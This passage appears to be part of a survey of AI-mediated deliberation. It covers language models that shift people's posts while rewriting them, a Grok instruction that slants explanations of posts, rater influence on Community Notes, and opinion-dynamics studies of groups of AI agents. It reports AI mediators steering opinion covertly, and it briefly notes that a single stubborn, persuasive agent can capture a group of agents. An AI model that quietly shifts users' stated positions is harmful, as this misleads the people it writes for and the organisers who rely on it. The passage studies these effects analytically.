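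An organiser can fix this bias more easily than most, because the order in which a mediator reads anonymous opinions is arbitrary, unlike the order of speeches in a parliament. If the order stays the same in every round, people in the middle of the list have less weight throughout. Shuffling the opinions before each round gives everyone the same weight on average. If there are only one or two rounds, the organiser could also have the mediator draft several statements from differently shuffled lists and then combine them.

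### Edits that change a position

Mediators also change individual opinions when they rewrite them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* measured such changes before modelling an AI with a leaning. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, nuclear energy, school uniforms and the minimum wage. One task was to turn a one-sentence argument into a social media post, and the other was to improve an existing post. The researchers instructed the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning.

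The team scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by combining five classifiers, which compared it with texts that people had already labelled as for or against. They used equal numbers of posts from each side where they could, so a mediator that only made everyone sound more moderate, or more extreme, would produce changes on the two sides that roughly cancelled out. They left out edits that reversed a writer's position, because few people would publish those, though including them made little difference.

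The changes did not cancel out. Gemma 3 12B, which later supplied the rewriting rule for the network simulations, shifted the posts it improved by a statistically significant amount on every topic. The shift was against atheism and in favour of every other topic. Most of the other models showed similar patterns. Repeated use could amplify such shifts through a network, as the calculations in the section on leaning mediators showed.

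The topics included Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and Gemma's edits moved posts in favour of both, so the shifts don't look partisan. A simpler explanation for at least some of them is that polishing a post makes its tone more positive, and the classifiers count a positive tone as support. If so, the direction in which a mediator leans might depend on how the organiser words the question. The same mediator could pull a group towards banning school uniforms if the question proposed a ban, and towards keeping them if it proposed that instead. Testing the mediator with both wordings would show whether this happens.

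A model's stated opinion is a poor guide to how it will edit. Across models and topics, the correlation between the position a model expressed directly and the direction in which it shifted people's posts was 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation. On atheism, the models' direct answers favoured it, but their edits shifted posts against it. An organiser who chose a mediator for its neutral answers to political questionnaires would therefore have little assurance that its edits were neutral.

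These measurements are closer to the quantities in the theory than a representativeness gap is, because they record a position before and after. They are more reliable for the direction of the pull than for the fidelity k. Tsirtsis and colleagues kept only posts that the classifiers had placed on the correct side, which favours posts whose scores were a little too extreme by chance. After an edit, those scores would tend to fall back towards the middle even if the edit had changed nothing, so a line fitted to the data would underestimate k. On a balanced set of posts, this affects both sides about equally and leaves the average direction unchanged. To check that the scores respond to real changes, the team told the models to adopt an ideological viewpoint, and the edits shifted as expected. But no human readers judged whether the edited posts seemed to take a different position, which the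 team lists as a gap for future work.

### One instruction in X's "Explain this post"

The same team examined a feature already in public use on X. Users can click "Explain this post" next to a post to get background from Grok, xAI's language model. The explanation can change what readers take from the post, though the post itself stays the same.

X has published the instructions that the feature gives to Grok, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce it. They found 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts on abortion that were still online, each from a different account, and requested five explanations per post. Each explanation contains three claims, for a total of 1,170. Another language model, GPT-5.4, classified each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

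When a post was pro-choice, 35% of the claims supported its position and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, more than half of the claims supported it and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated explanations of the same posts, the team estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% interval: 9 to 38) and 4 points more likely to contradict a pro-choice post than a pro-life one (1 to 8).

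The instructions contain four guidelines on what makes a good explanation, and the researchers repeated the test with each one removed in turn. Only one significantly increased both biases. It tells Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is slang for being unapologetic about an unpopular view). This guideline raised the difference in support by 20 points and the difference in opposition by 5. Without it, neither difference was statistically significant.

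This is stronger evidence about cause than the other studies in this section offer, because the researchers changed only one thing. It also shows that a language model's leaning isn't fixed. The guideline never mentions abortion, and whoever wrote it may not have thought about the subject. A deliberation's organisers could introduce a leaning just as easily with a harmless-sounding request to "highlight bold ideas" or "find a practical way forward". Anyone testing the mediator should therefore use its complete instructions and repeat the test whenever those change.

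The audit covers only 78 posts on one topic, all from 2016. With so few posts, the interval for the main effect is wide, and a difference of a few points could remain without the guideline. The team also did not have people check whether GPT-5.4 classified the claims fairly. Errors that affected one side more than the other could distort the overall difference, but they are less likely to explain why it nearly vanished when one guideline was missing.

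### Whose input counts on Polis and Community Notes

Tests like these leave out a basic source of unequal influence: some people contribute far more than others. Two platforms that combine votes by published methods give some idea of how much this matters. Neither needs a language model to combine votes, but each selects, as a mediator does, which statements represent a divided public.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes two measures that Polis (also written Pol.is) calculates after sorting voters into clusters. A statement is representative of a cluster if the cluster's members are much more likely than everyone else to vote a certain way on it. A statement has "group-informed consensus" if people both inside and outside each cluster are likely to approve of it. On the second measure, a cluster with 5% of the participants can prevent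 a statement from ranking highly, so its members have more influence per person than they would in a simple count of votes.

Participants can add statements throughout a Polis conversation, so the table of votes is mostly empty, as *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 conversations, notes. People who vote on the first day and never return don't vote on statements added later. A platform that estimates approval from the existing votes relies on whoever was present, and the most persistent participants vote on the most statements. The study's subtitle names the developer, the convener and the participant as people who shape a conversation.

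Better evidence on unequal participation comes from Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's. The algorithm models each rating as depending on the rater's generosity, the note's helpfulness, and whether the rater and the note lean the same way politically. It estimates all of these from the ratings and displays notes whose estimated helpfulness is high after adjusting for shared politics.

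In a simplified example, raters on the left have a leaning of −1, those on the right have a leaning of +1, and a rating equals the note's helpfulness plus the product of the rater's and the note's leanings. A note with a helpfulness of 0.2 and a leaning of 0.6 gets 0.8 from the right and −0.4 from the left. A note with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a leaning of 0.1 gets 0.6 from the right and 0.4 from the left. If 90% of raters are on the right, the first note has the higher average rating (0.68 against 0.58), but the algorithm ranks the second higher because its helpfulness is greater. In principle, then, a majority cannot get its preferred note ranked higher by numbers alone.

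A small share of raters supplies most of the ratings. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the most active 1% of raters gave 23.1% of all ratings and the top 10% gave 61.5%. An average member of the top 1% therefore gave about 54 times as many ratings as an average member of the bottom 90%. The paper points out that these raters disproportionately affect the political scale that the algorithm constructs, so they influence even notes they don't rate. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that more active raters also concentrate more on posts by particular authors.

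Researchers can test raters' influence on Community Notes by removing some ratings and running the algorithm again. A count of ratings alone doesn't measure influence, for the same reason that a representativeness gap doesn't. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reran the algorithm to find out why some notes disappear after X has displayed them. Ratings become more polarised once a note is public. Excluding later ratings from the people most likely to be partisan about a note showed that negative ratings from a small group of opponents had substantially reduced its support across groups and contributed to its removal. Requiring agreement between opposing sides protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also gives a few determined opponents something close to a veto.

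Missing ratings can also cause helpful notes to be withheld. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated 2,000 raters who each rated all of 2,000 notes, and the algorithm wrongly withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones. In larger simulations, which varied how polarised the raters were and how much they preferred to rate notes from their own side, it withheld more than 40% of helpful notes in every condition. The simulations depend on assumptions about raters, but the results suggest that even a well-designed rule can fail if people choose what to respond to.

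Community Notes also changes who may take part. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that since September 2022, raters have gained points when their rating matches a note's eventual status and lost points when it doesn't, and that newcomers need a minimum score before they can write notes. The score is meant to favour people with a record of accuracy, but it measures agreement with the outcome. Someone who is right when most others are wrong loses points, and anyone who wants to write notes has a reason to guess the result instead of giving an honest opinion. An AI mediator that gave more weight to people whose earlier views were close to the final statements would create the same incentive.

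Even on this unusually open platform, outsiders cannot tell from the ratings who read a note and chose not to rate it, whether several accounts belong to one person, or which ratings people gave only to protect their score. Much more is hidden when a language model does the summarising. Participants usually see the final text but not the full instructions, the exact model version, the rejected drafts or the other opinions the model was given. Without these, outsiders cannot rerun the process with an opinion removed. Researchers studying "Explain this post" could copy the published instructions, but they could not measure how many people read the explanations or changed their minds afterwards.

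European law offers limited help. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to let approved researchers study "systemic risks", but Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a court would count a slant in AI-edited text as one. The organisers of a deliberation could publish the mediator's instructions and model version without waiting for a court ruling. They could also let any participant request the test Zaghouani proposes, which generates a new summary without that participant's contribution. They might not be able to publish participants' opinions on a sensitive subject, but an independent auditor could run the same test without revealing who wrote what.

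## Deliberation among AI agents that stand in for people

Researchers who study deliberation among people usually see each person revise their answer only once or twice. With AI agents, they can record every answer, repeat the discussion from the same starting point and fit a convergence model to each step. Some studies use these agents only as experimental subjects, while in others each agent represents a particular person.

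### A hidden belief behind the stated opinions

In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) gave groups of three agents a list of symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Each agent picked the five most likely diseases from a list of 42 and gave each a probability. It then revised its answer five times. Before each revision, it read its own previous answer and one other agent's, along with the reasons given. The agents formed a ring, so every answer eventually affected the whole group. The researchers ran ten cases three times with each of three language models, for a total of 90 runs.

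The groups often did something that averaging rules out. The probability of the correct disease rose above the highest value that any of the three agents had started with. In one run on a COVID case it climbed from 0.60 to 0.93, although the agents had begun in near agreement. To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu add a hidden belief to the DeGroot rule. For each disease, agent i's next probability is

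xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + c(xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)) + gᵢ(bᵢ − xᵢ(t)).

Here xⱼ is the other agent's probability and c is the strength of its pull. The hidden belief bᵢ never appears in the conversation, but it pulls on the agent with strength gᵢ in every round. When gᵢ = 0, the update is the DeGroot rule. When the hidden belief equals the agent's starting opinion, the update is a form of Friedkin and Johnsen's model.

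The new opinion is still a weighted average, but the average now includes the agent's hidden belief, which can lie outside the range of the stated opinions. Suppose that all three agents start at 0.60 and share a hidden belief of 0.98 with a strength of 0.34. In each round they cover 34% of the remaining distance to 0.98, so they move to 0.73, 0.81, 0.87, 0.91 and 0.93 over the first five rounds. In the long run, the starting opinions have no influence on where such a group ends up. If every agent has the same strength, the group's average settles at the average of the hidden beliefs.

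The recorded changes can be used to estimate an agent's hidden belief. In the example, the agents rise by 0.129 from 0.60 and then by 0.085 from 0.729. If each change is plotted against its starting value, the line through the two points has a slope of −0.34, which gives the strength, and reaches zero at 0.98, which is the hidden belief. Real changes are noisier and also depend on the other agent, so Pokharel and Dantu write each change as a sum of three unknowns (c, gᵢ and the product gᵢbᵢ), each multiplied by a known number. Ordinary least squares finds the values that minimize the squared errors, and dividing the product by gᵢ gives bᵢ. This estimate is unreliable when gᵢ is close to zero.

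### Predicting runs the model has not seen

A model with more adjustable numbers almost always fits the data used to estimate them better. Pokharel and Dantu therefore estimated each model's numbers from two of the three runs of each case and predicted the round-to-round changes in the third. The table gives the share of the variance in those changes that each model explained, averaged over the ten cases. A negative value means the predictions were worse than assuming the average change every time.

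| Language model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden belief | Cases where hidden belief predicted best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 2 of 10 |

The hidden belief clearly helps for Llama, makes little difference for Qwen and fails for gpt-oss. Yet even for gpt-oss, it explained 61% of the variance in the runs used for fitting, so a good fit to past rounds is weak evidence in this field.

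The estimated strength was about the same for all three models, between 0.34 and 0.36, but the position of the hidden beliefs differed. Llama's lay well outside the range of starting opinions in 92% of runs, while those of the other two models were usually close to it. Llama groups left the starting range by more than 0.10 in 77% of runs, compared with 23% for Qwen and 27% for gpt-oss. This contrast depends on the threshold, because all three left the range by at least 0.02 in about three quarters of runs.

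The evidence for the model is limited. It comes from one language model, one task and ten cases. Each held-out run repeated a case already used to fit the model, so the results don't show that a hidden belief estimated on one patient predicts anything about the next. Even for Llama, the confidence interval for the strength of the pull included zero for 46% of the agents. Leaving the range was not associated with better diagnoses either, since Llama groups favoured the correct disease at the end of 43% of runs, while the other two models did so in 57%.

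Agents' answers might also climb out of the range because the agents treat agreement as new evidence. If two doctors with independent evidence each put the probability of one of two equally common diseases at 0.60, together they should put it at 0.69. If agents repeated this calculation in every round, their estimates would keep climbing, as in the loop that Qiu and colleagues analysed. Having agents revise their answers alone would help to separate the two explanations.

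*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) included such a control. It measured how eight small language models changed the probability they gave a claim after hearing another agent's probability. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the new answers fell outside the range of the two opinions. In seven of the eight models, most of these answers did not go against the model's own drift when it heard from no other agent. This suggests that the pull comes from within the model, and it can be towards error. For four of the models, simulated populations based on these measurements became confident in widely believed falsehoods.

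### Why another team found ordinary averaging

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found more support for the classical rules in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*. Five agents discussed "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds, with initial stances ranging from strongly positive to strongly negative. A program scored the sentiment of each post, and the team fitted both the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen rules to the scores. They judged the discussions largely consistent with Friedkin–Johnsen for four of the five language models, all except Mistral Large. The average anchoring was low, between 0.02 and 0.18.

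The two results can both be right. Noah is fictional, so a language model is unlikely to have a hidden belief about him, but it has been trained on a lot of text about symptoms. The prompts also told agents to combine others' messages with their own previous opinions, and in the Friedkin–Johnsen runs the agents could still see their first post. The experiment shows that language models can follow an averaging rule when the instructions describe one, but it is weaker evidence of what they do on a subject they know.

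He and colleagues also measured fit on the same rounds they used for estimation, and their estimates of influence look unstable. In a group of five different models, the eigenvector calculation applied to the fitted DeGroot weights gives Mistral Large 36% of the influence and GPT-4o mini 7%. The Friedkin–Johnsen weights, from a separate discussion, imply that Mistral Large's first opinion would eventually account for over 99% of every agent's opinion, because the other agents are barely anchored to their own first opinions. The estimates may be unstable partly because agents soon come close to agreement, after which further rounds provide little information about who influences whom.

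Earlier work suggested that agents may share a tendency to favour what their models learned in training. According to Pokharel and Dantu, Chuang and colleagues (2024) found that networks of language models tended towards accurate consensus and split into camps only when prompts gave them confirmation bias.

### Stubborn agents and their place in the network

If groups of AI agents follow the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, one agent can gain a great deal of influence by never changing its opinion. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the influence of a fully stubborn agent in three network positions. The table applies these formulas to a group in which every other agent's final opinion is based 70% on what it hears and 30% on its own starting belief, with equal weight given to each available neighbour.

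| Position of the stubborn agent | Share of the group's final average, 6 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 75% | 70% |
| Fully connected group | 43% | 3% |
| Edge of a star | 31% | 2% |

Adding agents to a group weakens a stubborn agent's influence unless that agent is at the centre of the network, where a mediator sits. Abedini and colleagues report that the rule closely matched the behaviour of real AI groups across several model families and tasks, and that a single stubborn and persuasive agent could take over a group. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) also identifies the best-connected agents as the most efficient targets for an attacker. Its agents played a naming game, in which a population has to settle on a shared convention and no option is correct.

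Dhayalkar found almost the opposite. In simulations of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds, up to 10% of them stayed at a probability of 0.95 whatever they heard. Under the DeGroot rule with a weight of one half on each neighbour met, the other agents would have climbed from 0.5 to about 0.85. In the simulations, the population's average moved by at most 0.15. A pull from within the model could explain this, since it protects a group against holdouts as anchoring does. The form of the messages probably matters too, since Dhayalkar's agents heard a probability in a standard wording, while Abedini and colleagues' attackers could make arguments.

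Dhayalkar concludes that stubborn agents fragment a population instead of capturing it, because fewer simulations ended in consensus. The drop may partly reflect the definition of consensus, which required a standard deviation below 0.12. If 10% of a population sits at 0.95 and everyone else agrees on 0.14, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the simulation would not count as consensus even though 90% of the population agrees.

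The claim in the paper's title is also stronger than its main test supports. The network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average. But averaging also predicts much the same final average for every network when starting opinions are unrelated to position and nobody dominates a large network. Connectivity should mainly affect how quickly agents agree. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that denser networks of agents agreed in fewer rounds, at some risk of amplifying early errors.

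In Dhayalkar's simulations, the wording of the messages had a larger effect than how the agents were connected. With everything else identical, changing the messages from neutral to assertive lowered the final average for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.76 to 0.48. All eight models are small and well behind the current frontier, so these figures may not carry over to the systems organisers would use today.

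### Simulated lawmakers with fixed positions

The agents in Gudiño-Rosero's simulation represented 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties, and each drew on its lawmaker's votes, speeches and other documents from 2003 to 2023. For each of 12 proposals that later went to a popular vote, every agent wrote a fixed position that had to match its lawmaker's recorded vote.

A mediator read the positions of one party's agents and wrote four short statements. Each agent noted what a statement got right, left out or distorted, and wrote a sentence on how much it agreed, which a program converted to a rating from 1 to 5. The mediator then took the statement with the highest average rating and used the agents' comments on it to write four more. This continued for five rounds.

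To measure coverage, Gudiño-Rosero sorted each party's lawmakers into factions by their voting records. A statement covers a faction if the faction's members give it an average rating of at least 3.75, and all factions count equally, regardless of size. After five rounds, the mediator's statements covered significantly more factions than the party's own press release in 47 of 62 comparisons. The next table lists the five largest parties in the study. Its last column shows how closely the agents' ratings of press releases matched ratings based on the same lawmakers' later speeches.

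| Party | Proposals with better coverage than the press release | Correlation with speech-based ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 0.22 |

The Centre has one of the best results for coverage and one of the worst for matching speeches. Its agents evidently liked the mediator's statements, but that is weak evidence that the lawmakers would. When Gudiño-Rosero used speeches to rate the press releases instead, the Liberals' result fell from 9 of 10 to 3 of 7, while the Centre's stayed high at 6 of 7.

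The comparison also favours the mediator, because it revised its text in response to the same agents that then rated it. The writers of the press releases had no feedback from those agents and had other aims, such as projecting unity. The counts also compare the whole procedure with a press release, so they don't isolate what the repeated rounds added.

More rounds need not improve coverage, because the procedure selects statements by their average rating. Suppose a party has factions of five, four, two and two members, and the two larger factions rate a statement 4.5 while the two smaller ones rate it 3. The statement averages 4.04 and covers half the factions. It beats a statement that everyone rates 3.9, which covers all four. An organiser who wanted broad coverage would do better to select for it directly.

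### Habermolt

On the platform described in *Habermolt*, agents represent living users, who can correct them. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and uses them to write opinions in deliberations the user may never have heard of. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick a winner from the agents' own statements. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

When a statement arrives after some agents have voted, the platform inserts it in the middle of each of those agents' rankings and recalculates the winner. This placement can decide the result, although the paper describes the middle as an unbiased starting position. Suppose 15 agents have ranked statements A, B, C and W, and somebody adds N.

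| Number of agents | Original ranking | Ranking with N inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | W, A, B, C | W, A, N, B, C |
| 2 | W, B, C, A | W, B, N, C, A |
| 2 | W, C, A, B | W, C, N, A, B |
| 3 | A, B, W, C | A, B, N, W, C |
| 3 | B, C, W, A | B, C, N, W, A |
| 3 | C, A, W, B | C, A, N, W, B |

W wins at first because it beats A, B and C by 9 to 6 each. N then beats W by 9 to 6 and loses to A, B and C by only 8 to 7. Because N beats W and W beats the others, N has a path of strength 9 to every rival, and no path back is stronger than 8. N therefore wins before any of the 15 agents has evaluated it. The agents can correct their rankings later, but the platform's records held exactly one ranking per agent in each deliberation, which suggests that they seldom did.

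A more basic problem is that the agents sound alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between opinions in the same deliberation was 0.745 when agents wrote from their notes and 0.649 when they had first interviewed the user on the topic. However, only 33 opinions followed an interview, and users who complete one may already have more distinctive views. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes opened with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran on their own software were just as similar to one another. The paper suggests that the language model's own view may be replacing what the agent knows about its user, as a strong hidden belief would.

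Of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted, or may never have looked at it.

The platform's winning statements did well in a comparison of ten methods for producing such statements, though the judges were language models, not users. According to the paper, there is a trade-off between how well a statement represents the agents and whether it is specific enough to act on, but the evidence for this depends on the judge. When a single model read all the opinions and wrote a specific proposal, one judge preferred the proposal to a plain summary in 26% of decisive comparisons and the other in 87%.

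### What AI groups can show about people

Similar AI agents are a poor substitute for a varied public. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compares 1,980 discussions, each among five AI agents, with human citizens' assemblies on similar topics. The agents were as respectful as people and gave reasons as well, but their initial views were only about a third as diverse. Their views then moved further apart, whereas people's usually move closer together. Giving the agents different personas did not restore the human pattern. Some of the widening may be random variation, because a group that starts close to agreement has little room to converge. Even so, an organiser who used these agents to forecast a real assembly would get the direction of change wrong.

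Shared errors also make large AI groups less informative than they look. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 agents is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. Agents built on the same language model may well have errors this correlated on a subject where the model's own belief outweighs what their users told them.

AI groups are better suited to testing the mediator, because a tester can hold the agents' positions fixed and repeat each test hundreds of times. AI groups can also reveal faults in a procedure before people use it. In one version of an experiment in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), agents representing different stakeholders responded to a moderator's compromise. None rejected it outright, but every agent wanted a different change, so no debate reached full agreement and a process that stopped only at unanimity would never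 have finished.

Simulations cannot show how far people rely on a mediator or how firmly they stay anchored. A plausible result also doesn't show that the agents represented anyone well. *Habermolt* cites a proposal by Jarrett and colleagues (2025) that an agent should lead to the same collective outcome as the person it represents would have. In a large election, almost any agent would pass that test because a single ballot seldom changes the winner, but a thousand agents with the same bias could change it together. A stricter test would have a random sample of users rank the statements themselves before seeing their agents' rankings, then check whether the agents' rankings all differ from the users' in the same direction.
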